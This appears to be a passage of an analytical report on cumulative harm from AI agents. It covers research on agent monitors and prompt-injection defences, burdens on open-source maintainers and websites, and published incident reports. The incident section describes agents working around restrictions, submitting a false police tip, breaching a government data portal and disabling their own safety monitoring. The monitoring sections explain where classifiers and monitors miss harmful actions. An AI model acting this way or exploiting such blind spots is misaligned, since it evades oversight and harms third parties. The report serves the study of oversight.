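
### Did the limits cause the results?

Comparing conditions before and after a limit is the easiest way to judge it, but it can mislead badly. Nitrogen in the Chesapeake has fallen partly because national air pollution laws reduced power plant and car emissions, some of which land in the watershed. These cuts would have happened without the budget. Weather also matters, because a wet year washes much more fertiliser off the fields than a dry one. The programme therefore uses average weather in its model, so its headline figures describe the expected effect of the measures, while the water itself may respond years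 later.

Sage-grouse numbers rise and fall over cycles of roughly a decade, so a limit introduced at a low point can look successful for several years. Comparing protected areas with unprotected ones doesn't solve the problem, because Wyoming drew its protected areas around the densest populations and largely avoided existing gas fields. The birds inside would probably have done better anyway.

Better recording or detection can raise a total. The EU began recording every small subsidy in 2026, so the recorded total will probably rise even if governments grant no more than before. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each year from 2019 to 2023, but a higher number in a later year could mean more evasion or better detection.

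Before-and-after figures are more convincing when the change is sudden, large and directly connected to the rule. TIGTA counted 241 investigations in 2012 in which the tax agency used civil procedures to seize money for structuring, 227 in 2013 and 171 in 2014. After the October 2014 policy change, the number dropped to 22. It was already falling, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have cut it by almost 90% in one year. The figures don't show whether people then split their deposits more often.

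Operators of agents can get better evidence than any of these programmes produced, because they can introduce a limit at some places before others. An operator that serves 40 similar clinics could choose 20 at random, apply the limit there for a month and compare the hours lost at those clinics with the hours lost at the other 20. This works only if the agents don't move their spare bookings to the clinics without the limit, so the operator would have to check whether losses there had risen.

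## Experiments on monitoring AI agents

Several research groups tested monitors for AI agents in 2026. Most of the tests measured how often a check stops one dangerous action. A few groups tested monitors that keep track of what an agent has already done, which is necessary for any running total of harm.

### Checking one action at a time

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for a user's approval with a classifier. Anthropic announced in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

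The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which errs towards blocking, gives a yes or no. If the filter flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tried this on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user had authorised. The full classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a vague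 request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite its history.

People do worse, at least when they approve actions one by one. They accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session with one request swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a typical tester as a second check would have helped little.

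The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study may understate how careful people are with their own code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The testers' attention also fell as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Cumulative harm builds up over many approvals, so people are least likely to notice it late in a session, when the most has accumulated. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but the gap suggests that people would look harder at one request to approve the combined effect of hundreds of actions than at a separate request for each action.

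All these tests score single actions. The classifier can still flag a large cumulative effect if one command causes all of it, as when an agent at Anthropic tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster at once. The product keeps running counts only of refusals, and these determine when it turns to a person. In the hypothetical clinic example, the classifier would allow all 12,000 spare bookings, so the counts would stay at zero.

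### Predicting trouble from a sequence of steps

Reading a confidential file and sending an email can each be routine, but together they can leak the file's contents. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such combinations before the last step.

The monitor tracks three facts about an agent: the most sensitive data it has seen (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels), and how far its actions can be undone (three levels). This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each state to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has only read sensitive data is at the mild level. If it then uses a network tool, it moves to critical, or to violated if the result can't be undone.

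The researchers treated an agent's progress through these levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. They estimated the chances from 285 traces, or records of complete runs. At each step, an agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of rising to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that a mild agent reaches a violation within two steps is therefore

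0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) = 0.235,

or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%. The figure varies greatly by task, from 85% for communication tasks to under 5% for system administration and debugging, so the monitor uses separate estimates for each type. It raises an alarm when the chance of a violation in the next few steps passes a threshold.

In the model, every risk level has some chance of getting worse at each step, so every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs forever. This result has little bearing on agents that stop after about eight steps, the average in the experiment.

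To test the monitor, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 40 simulated tasks several times each, which produced 357 traces, and held back 72 of them. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations in those 72 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps early, and raised false alarms on 4of the 34 other traces. For comparison, a language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations (52.6%) and raised 13 false alarms. When it could see the three most recent actions, it caught two more violations but raised three more false alarms.

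The gap between 94.7% and 52.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because rules like the monitor's also produced most of the labels that determined what counted as a violation. This gave the monitor an advantage over the judge, which had to decide what was unsafe without those rules. The rules also didn't take an email's content into account, so an agent that removed all the private details from a summary before sending it could still count as a violator.

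Task type alone would have predicted the results almost as well. All 100 communication traces counted as violations, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 other traces (12%). The monitor caught 95% of violations on its test set, with a 12% false-alarm rate. Monitoring the steps may still help, but this experiment can't show that it does.

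The monitor also can't detect repetition. It records the highest level of data and tools an agent has reached, which doesn't change when the agent repeats an action. An agent that sends sixty identical reminders looks the same as one that sends a single reminder. The method is suited to detecting harmless steps that combine into one harmful action, which is a different problem from small harms that add up.

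### Running totals within one task

Restarting a computer service once can be routine maintenance, but restarting it repeatedly keeps it offline. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) use this example in *RATION* to argue that an agent's permissions should depend on accumulated risk. Their system is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent in a web page or file.

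The system, RATION, takes some limits from the user's request and others from past runs of similar tasks. Before the task begins, a language model extracts any restrictions in the request, such as one permitted email recipient, at most $200 per transfer, or no more than three emails in total. From the past runs, the system lists the tools used and records three totals: tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processed. It normally sets each threshold at the 95th percentile, a level that 95% of harmless past runs did not exceed.

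RATION blocks a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses an unlisted tool. When an agent reaches a threshold set from past runs, RATION instead holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, and would be about 577 after ten interventions.

Raising the limit whenever an agent reaches it makes sense for interruptions, because about one harmless run in twenty will cross any given threshold and should be able to finish. But such a limit can't guarantee a maximum total. An operator who needs a guarantee has to add a fixed ceiling or involve a person. Du and colleagues suggest involving a person in systems with a user present.

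On DTap, the hardest of four sets of tests, the system cut the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of their users' tasks than before. On the other three sets, no more than 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

Running totals contributed more to this in some tests than in others. The researchers switched on one kind of control at a time and measured the share of attacks that still succeeded.

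| Controls switched on | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

On the telecom tasks, the two controls that keep totals account for 2.5 of the 35.9 points of improvement, and the thresholds from past runs stopped no further attacks. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, the controls that keep totals account for 17.8 of 52.3 points, or about a third. These shares depend on the order in which the controls were added, since a later control can stop only the attacks that earlier ones missed. With the thresholds added, the share of AgentDyn tasks that agents completed when there was no attack fell from 70% to 63%, although that difference is within the margin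 of error.

Du and colleagues also tested ordinary accidents, which are closer to cumulative harm. In one scenario, a web page the user had asked for was missing, so agents searched places the user had not mentioned. Without a defence, 83% of runs became unsafe in this way. The best rival defence reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero. The reported percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so there were probably very few runs.

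A percentile describes what is usual, which may still be harmful. If past scheduling agents at the clinic normally made four spare bookings a day, a threshold based on their records would allow at least four. Updating the records regularly could make this worse, just as taking a new baseline of a marsh before each project hides the damage from earlier ones. The totals also cover only one task. Each user's agent starts from zero, so 3,000 agents can together waste 3,000 hours without any of them doing anything unusual.

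### A reserve budget for many actions

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, limits agents' actions with a budget for estimated losses, much as insurers stop selling policies when the money they hold in reserve can't support any more. Before an agent makes a payment or deletes data, the system compares the action with a safer substitute, makes a cautious estimate of the extra loss, and deducts that amount from the budget. If too little is left, the agent has to use the substitute, which might be a draft for a person to approve.

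The system deducts the amount before the action happens, and agents that share a budget use one ledger. Two agents therefore can't both spend the last of the reserve. The European subsidy register lacks this protection.

If the chances of each estimate being too low add up to no more than 5% over all the actions, then with at least 95% probability the total loss never exceeds the total deducted from the budget. Split equally, this allows each estimate a 0.05% chance of being too low for 100 actions, and a 0.000005% chance for a million. The earlier arithmetic divided a limit among many actions in the same way, which is why the permitted harm per action was so small. A budget that covers more actions therefore needs more cautious estimates, which use it up sooner.

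Chen tested the idea on simulated refunds, on database work, and on published records of an AI agent serving simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The refund simulation also counted wrongly refusing a customer as a loss, so a system could not score well by blocking everything. Agents without a budget lost $302 on average. Agents with a budget of 200 units lost $42, but they could use only 40% of their authority, weighted by how consequential each action was. With 1,000 units, agents could use all of their authority, but they lost as much as agents without a budget.

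The smallest budget that released half of the agents' authority was 289 units for refunds and 6,457 for the database, so an operator can't copy a limit from one setting to another. A small increase in the database budget, from 6,250 to 6,500 units, raised the share of runs that carried out a destructive action from 0% to 53% and the average loss from $227 to $947.

That jump occurred because deleting a single table requires a reserve of roughly 6,400 units. The same fact explains the most striking result, from a live trial in which three language models worked on a real database. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented all the loss in all 30 runs, but one harmful action would have required more than ten times that budget, so a good check on single actions could have done as well.

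A test of small payments is more relevant to cumulative harm. In Chen's original design, payments below a cap needed no reserve, much like actions in an operator's lowest tier. A $500 refund needed 675 units, which a budget of 500 would refuse, while ten $50 coupons needed none. Chen corrected this by adding up payments for each combination of merchant and customer over a rolling period, with

reserve = 1.5 × (total − 50) = 1.5 × (500 − 50) = 675.

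The coupons now need the same reserve as the refund, and the system prices the whole set before it allows any of them. Unlike the American rule for adding up cash deposits, Chen's system can also block the payment. The test used a temporary ledger and a fixed period, so it doesn't show how well the method would work over months of real traffic.

Chen's scheme would treat a clinic booking as a commitment to a third party, so each booking would count against the budget. One operator with 3,000 scheduling agents could give them a shared budget for each clinic, measured in lost minutes. But if the operator grouped bookings by clinic and customer, as the coupon test grouped payments, each customer would have a separate total of only 60 lost minutes a day.

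### Quotas and rules that depend on earlier actions

A simpler way to keep a total is to allow a fixed number of uses. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing such permissions. In its main example, an agent may send the public parts of a report to Alice once. The agent must get her address from a designated directory and run the report through a step that removes the private fields. The user and the application both set quotas, and the agent needs enough left under each. A failed attempt still counts against the quotas, because the system may not know whether the message went out.

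Agenra's rules can also refer to earlier actions. For example, a rule might require a review between reading a record and sending it. The core of the program that enforces these rules comes with mathematical proofs that it follows them.

The researchers also studied what happens when someone later changes the rules. Suppose an agent may delete A once and B once, and the system uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the B permission to cover A as well, deleting A may use up that permission, and the agent can then no longer delete B, although the original rules allowed it to delete both. The change also lets an agent delete A twice, which the original rules forbade. The researchers wrote 51 test revisions, and their checks approved all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one.

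A revision that keeps existing tasks working can still make the total unsafe. If someone raises the quota for sending the report from one to two, every old task still works and the revision passes, but the agent can now send the report twice. Operators therefore can't use proofs about quotas to decide what the quota should be. A separate analysis checks every possible sequence of actions up to a given length for forbidden outcomes. It took under a second for sequences of length six and about two and a half minutes for length eight. Cumulative harm often involves thousands of actions, so this search can't replace counting them.

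In live trials, attacks made an unguarded agent running the model Qwen send private material in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand each reduced this to zero. The attacks still disrupted the agent's work, since it completed only 5 of the 20 tasks with Agenra, the simple guard or no guard.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a language model write new rules for each task. The model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but nothing an attacker could have altered. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who paid last week, the agent must first list recent transactions. It can then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount that person sent. If the rules only listed which tools the agent may use, it could pay anyone any amount.

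The researchers checked whether Sapien's rules would still prevent an attack if the attacker already controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, a collection of mostly short tasks, the rules prevented 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for lists of permitted tools. Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the attacks misuse tools that the tasks need. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, the rules prevented 62–85% of attacks, compared with 22–35% for tool lists. Agents completed almost as many tasks with the rules as without them. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with the rules and 548 without, mostly because writing the rules takes time.

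These results are good evidence that a monitor benefits from knowing what happened earlier in a task. They provide less evidence about monitoring the combined effect of many actions. Sapien's rules can allow an action any number of times, and they often leave reading tools unrestricted so that the agent can explore. That is reasonable for protecting the user, but it doesn't protect a small website that thousands of agents visit at once.

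### Totals that nobody has tested

The memory of these systems is short, and most of them keep a separate record for each task.

| | What the system tracks | How far the record extends | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocked actions | One session | Asks a person or ends the process |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Highest risk reached | One task | Raises an alarm |
| Du and colleagues | Calls, text processed and amounts the user limited | One task | Blocks the call or asks the agent to reconsider |
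| Chen | Estimated losses | All actions under one budget | Substitutes a safer action or asks a person |
| Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues | Uses of each permission | One task | Refuses the call |
| Tiffany and colleagues | Earlier calls and their results | One task | Refuses the call and explains why |

Some researchers have tested detection across sessions, but for deliberate attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared monitors on two sets of 54 scenarios. In the harder set, some attacks were not visible in any single session. A monitor that read one session at a time detected about half the share of attacks in the harder set that it did in the easier one. The drop was just as large for a monitor that received the complete log of every session, even though the log fitted easily within the amount of text it could read. A third monitor, which kept only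 the 50 most relevant fragments from all sessions, was the only one whose detection rate held up on both sets. The experiment was small and used one family of models, and Azarafrooz presents it as a first look. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) also collects related evidence from many sessions to detect misuse.

The failure of the complete log is a warning to operators who plan to store everything and have a model read it. Adding up minor harm may be easier in one respect than piecing together an attack, because an ordinary program can count spare bookings and no one has to work out what they mean together. The hard parts are getting the records into one place and knowing how many spare bookings the clinic can tolerate.

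*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) presents a method for assigning responsibility for identifiable harmful events. The paper acknowledges that the method does not cover harm that builds up without any single event crossing a threshold, and it proposes monitoring whole populations of users as future research.

None of these experiments tested whether a monitor can limit individually harmless actions when agents from several unrelated operators all affect the same party. Most were also too small to detect slight harms, since a bias that takes 90,000 invoices to detect won't show up in 72 traces or five repeated runs.

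In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could simulate a clinic with 6,400 clinician hours a day and let agents from ten imaginary operators book appointments for users with ordinary, honest requests. They could compare four arrangements: reviewing each action separately, keeping a total for each task, keeping a total for each operator, and having the clinic keep a single total. For each arrangement, they would measure the hours wasted and the useful bookings refused, then repeat the test with more agents. They would not have to judge whether any single booking was harmful, because they would measure harm by the clinic's lost hours.

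## Cumulative burdens observed from deployed AI agents

Deployed agents from unrelated operators already use the same institutions, which those experiments did not test. The best records come from software projects that accept code from strangers. Some websites have measured how much automated traffic they receive, and AI developers have searched back through their own records for agent actions they never intended.

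### Code that takes seconds to write and much longer to check

On GitHub, the largest site for open-source software, anyone can copy a public project, change the code and submit a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to adopt the change. A maintainer works out what the change does, checks that it fits the rest of the project, perhaps asks for corrections, and then merges it into the project or closes the request.

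Writing a plausible change to an open source project used to require some knowledge of it, which limited how many people tried. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that AI can now produce a pull request in seconds, but reviewers, many of them volunteers, have to do as much work as before to check one.

Developers were merging about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. They merged 1.3 billion in the year to September 2026, or about 108 million a month, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as summarised in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

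Agents now start a large share of new pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) puts the number at more than 17 million a month in June 2026. The podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, dates the 17 million to March, which fits the annual report better. That report put agent-started pull requests at 110 million in September, about six times the March number, implying roughly 18 million in March. Agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% between March and September.

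These totals don't show whether the activity burdened anyone. They generally include private projects, where a company's staff may be reviewing work they asked for, and somebody accepted each merged request. To find a burden, researchers have to look at projects that receive requests from outside.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, used weekly data from 2023 and 2024 to project what 2025 would have looked like for 294 widely used projects if nothing had changed. Contributors opened about 520 more requests a week than projected, an increase of 6.8%. That averages fewer than two extra requests a week per project, but the growth was very uneven. At one project, Kibana, the weekly average rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

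Overall, the share of requests that maintainers merged was about 1% lower than projected. Among people who contributed to a project only once, it was 18% (about nine percentage points) lower than projected.

The projection gives this study a baseline, which most accounts of AI's burden on maintainers lack. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a false starting date of January 2024 and found no significant change in pull requests, which makes ordinary fluctuation a less likely explanation for the 2025 result. The evidence that AI was the cause is weaker, because they excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots and didn't identify which of the remaining requests involved AI. They chose 2025 because maintainers' complaints about AI converged then, and anything else that changed that year could have contributed.

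### Requests that maintainers called slop

Another way to attribute the burden is to count the pull requests that maintainers blame on AI. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose titles or labels called them AI slop, meaning low-quality generated work. They found 1,786, in only 76 projects. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May.

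Each of these requests was minor. Half of those that maintainers closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours, and the typical request drew one comment. The requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent only one, but two projects, Transformers and Click, received 745 of them. Their maintainers rejected 339 without giving a reason. The researchers suspect fatigue but acknowledge that the maintainers may have had a policy of not replying.

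For 76 of the requests, the maintainers cited duplication of another open request among their reasons. This waste appears only when submissions are considered together, since a second fix for the same bug is useless however good it is. To avoid it, even an agent that checked its own work perfectly would have to look at what others had submitted.

The count of 1,786 is a lower bound, because other projects may close such requests without labelling them. It also depends on maintainers' ability to recognise AI use, which only about 14% of the contributors disclosed at the outset. In 117 cases, a maintainer's only reason was that the request looked AI-generated, and some of these requests may have been written by inexperienced people. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that the rise since 2025 may also partly reflect the popularity of the word "slop".

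Outsiders can identify only a small part of what agents do on GitHub. Amplifying, which tracks pull requests that carry an agent's mark, lists daily averages for May to October 2026 that add up to about 4.2 million a month. GitHub's figure for September was 110 million. Private projects probably explain much of the gap. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that even GitHub's number is a minimum, because it covers only agents that GitHub can detect.

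### Is the growth mostly good?

In its February article, GitHub calls the growing volume of contributions a good thing, and says that most contributors act in good faith and that maintainers had to deal with noise long before AI. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) supports this view. In a million projects, the share of contributions with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, while maintainers rejected a smaller share of contributions.

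The figures from Afroz and colleagues also look better when the change in requests is multiplied by the change in the share merged. If requests were 6.8% above the projection and the merged share was 1.06% below it, projects merged about 1.068 × 0.9894 = 1.057 times as many changes as expected, or nearly 6% more. For one-time contributors, the same calculation gives about 13% fewer merged changes, even though they sent more requests.

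Projects accepted about 78% of the 33,707 agent-written pull requests studied in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which is also encouraging. Of these requests, 28.3% were merged within a minute, and projects accepted 68.7% of the rest. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so many of the instant merges were probably made by people accepting work from an agent they were directing. About 98% of the instant merges came from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, so the 28.3% is weak evidence about agents in general.

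The same study describes an "attention tax" on maintainers, who sometimes write feedback for an agent that never responds. Of 2,364 requests with human feedback, about 90 (3.8%) had no change for at least 14 days and were rejected. Reviewing the other requests must have taken far more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

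Merging a change doesn't prove that anyone needed it. Often the contributor gets a working feature or a line on a CV, while the maintainer has to look after the code for years. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who wanted a limited change, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. They did not reject requests just because AI wrote them.

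The growth is probably beneficial on the whole, since projects are accepting more work, but it can still seriously harm a particular project. The software project cURL used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports reduced the valid share from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, so staff had to check three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. Each report could take hours to check, and cURL ended the payments in January 2026.

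### GitHub's limit on open requests

In June 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests any one user may have open in their project at the same time. Someone who reaches the limit has to close a request, or get one merged, before opening another. Requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

GitHub therefore counts each user's open pull requests separately in each project. It admits that this does nothing about a person who opens requests in hundreds of projects at once. With a limit of three per project, one person could have 900 requests open across 300 projects and still be within the limit. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

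GitHub's limit also does little when many people send one request each, which is the more common pattern in the data from Raskin and colleagues. Click received 291 flagged requests from 256 people. If each person could only ever have sent one, Click would still have received 256, or 12% fewer. Across all 76 projects, the same rule would have removed about a third of flagged requests. GitHub's limit is looser because it counts only open requests. When a maintainer closes a bad request after a few hours, its author can open another.

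There is no good evidence yet on whether the limit worked. GitHub's announcement quotes three satisfied maintainers. One, from the Homebrew project, says the limit keeps requests at a level the maintainers can manage. But GitHub gave no before-and-after figures, and it had reason to choose satisfied users.

The number of flagged requests stopped rising at about the time the limit became available, with 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July. These counts don't show whether the limit worked either, because Raskin and colleagues did not record which projects had switched it on, and July was the only full month after it became available. Maintainers might also have labelled fewer requests because they were tired of labelling.

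Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents published between October 2025 and October 2026 about the pressure on pull requests. Projects most often reported responding by restricting contributions, but the documents contain no measurements of whether any response improved review. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted pull requests with similar projects that didn't. One obstacle is that GitHub's public data show a project's current settings but not when they changed. GitHub presumably has those dates and could make the comparison itself.

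Some projects have gone much further than setting a limit. Ghostty automatically closes requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for, and the web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers. Projects lose little code at first under such rules. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2% of the changes. The loss could be larger in the long term, because today's occasional contributor may be a maintainer in five years.

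Other projects use agents to deal with the backlog. Vercel's AI SDK, a software toolkit, had almost 800 open pull requests when it turned to agents in late June 2026 (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). But automated review may attract more work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its release in 2025. Pull requests from people went through review faster, but the number of requests rose sharply at first, and so did the maintainers' workload. Contributions from people later declined, while those from bot accounts stayed high and took longer to merge. Most of those bots followed fixed rules, so the result may not hold for AI agents.

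GitHub's own servers are under pressure as well. According to Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, GitHub's chief technology officer blamed agent-driven development for the load and raised the company's planned expansion from 10 times its capacity to 30 times. A project with five volunteers can't buy more of their time the way GitHub can buy more servers.

### Websites that machines read in bulk

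A website's capacity is easier to expand than a volunteer's, but someone still has to pay for it. Crawlers read the most pages. These programs download a page, follow its links and repeat the process across a whole site. Search engines and researchers have used them for decades, and AI companies now use them to collect text and images for training models. By contrast, an agent acting for a user opens the pages it needs for one task, such as checking a museum's opening hours.

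The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that its bandwidth use had risen 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots (Petrillo and Müller, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*). Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

Bots cost Wikimedia more to serve than people do because of the pages they request. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world, which can serve them cheaply. People mostly request those pages, but crawlers also request obscure ones, which have to come from the main data centres. The cost of a request therefore depends on what other readers have been looking at, which a crawler can't determine from the request itself.

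Smaller institutions have had worse trouble. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed libraries, museums and archives with online collections. Of the 43 that replied, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic. Twenty-seven blamed bots collecting training data, and another seven thought such bots might be contributing. Weinberg notes that one bot visiting once a month has no meaningful effect, but thousands visiting at the same time can take a collection offline.

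Institutions with problems were more likely to answer the survey, so 39 out of 43 is not an estimate for museums in general. Few respondents had been tracking bots before the trouble started, and many noticed the growth only when their sites failed, so most have no earlier count to compare with. Wikimedia has a baseline from January 2024, but that is late, since some of the surveyed institutions had seen bot traffic grow since 2021.

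Working out who is responsible is harder still. Some crawlers identify themselves honestly, but any program can claim to be another company's bot or an ordinary browser. One crawler used more than 200 internet addresses at once, so a site that limits each address separately would give it more than 200 allowances. Limits that stop such a crawler may also block legitimate readers and researchers.

A crawler's operator may not know its total traffic either. Petrillo and Müller say that big companies don't always have an overview of their traffic, and that several teams in one company may collect the same data. Keeping a running total would help the operator, which could then download the material once and share it internally. Wikimedia also sells heavy users a dedicated service, which is a cheaper way for them to get the material and helps pay for the infrastructure.

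These figures are good evidence of a burden from automated reading, but they don't show how much of it comes from agents acting for users, because Wikimedia's totals combine all kinds of bots. An agent's visit may also replace one that its user would have made, while a training crawler's visits are mostly additional. Replacing human visits still harms Wikipedia, which relies on readers to become editors and donors.

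Reuse also has benefits. Wikimedia exists to spread knowledge and encourages others to use its content, provided they credit it and help to sustain it. Many of the surveyed institutions were reluctant to require a login because it would hinder the people their collections are for. The reasonable aim is to make heavy reading affordable for the site without stopping it.

### What developers found in their own records

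Maintainers and website staff often can't tell who sent what they receive, but AI developers can search records of their own agents' actions. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

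In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and a report in The Business Times.

The delay was a failure of monitoring, but it isn't evidence of cumulative harm. A check on that submission alone could have stopped it, because inventing evidence about a murder is wrong however many other agents do it. The effect on the police was small because there was one tip and a filter caught it. If thousands of agents sent false tips, investigators might lose days or miss a genuine tip, which would be cumulative harm on top of the original wrong, but the published case doesn't show this happening.

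Across many runs, most of Anthropic's cases involved Claude meeting a restriction and working around it instead of stopping. A single record of this might reflect an odd response to a badly designed test, but the repetition suggests a tendency that could appear on other sites. Anthropic responded to the cases as a group by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Several were serious on their own. In June an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission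 to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The obvious remedy for these serious cases is better review of individual actions.

Nineteen cases can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched and how thoroughly. The cases are concentrated in May and June, which might mean that its agents later improved or that investigators examined those months more closely. Publishing cases is still useful, but a longer list doesn't prove that a company is worse, because a developer that never looks for cases will have none to publish.

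A developer that searches its records for bad actions will find the false tip and the breach, but it will miss ten thousand polite, permitted requests to the same small website, because none of them is an incident. To find cumulative harm, the developer could instead group its records by the site or institution each action reached, and ask the operators of those reached most often how they were coping. Even then, it would see only its own agents' share of the burden.

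## Designing oversight that counts across agents and operators

When agents from several operators burden the same clinic or website, someone has to add up all their actions and be able to refuse further ones. Current AI rules mostly deal with other matters, such as how a company controls its own systems and what it must report after a serious incident.

### What current rules ask for

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers guidance to organisations that deploy agents but doesn't oblige anyone to report harm or assess its total. Singapore has no law specifically about AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026).

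The guidance covers part of the problem. It warns that agents can overwhelm outside systems with requests, and suggests limiting how often they use a tool. In one of its case studies, a company called Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll, and the human resources director caps the total bank transfer before each monthly run. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits.

But the guidance also cites meeting scheduling as an easily reversible action, because the agent can reschedule. An operator that treated clinic appointments the same way would put spare bookings in its lowest tier. In another case study, an agent handles 60% of a company's IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. A reviewer who sampled the invented clinic's bookings would find nothing wrong with any single booking.

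The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. *Serious Incident (AI Definition)* lists the harms that qualify: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Losing fifteen minutes doesn't qualify, and a personal scheduling assistant probably isn't a high-risk system anyway.

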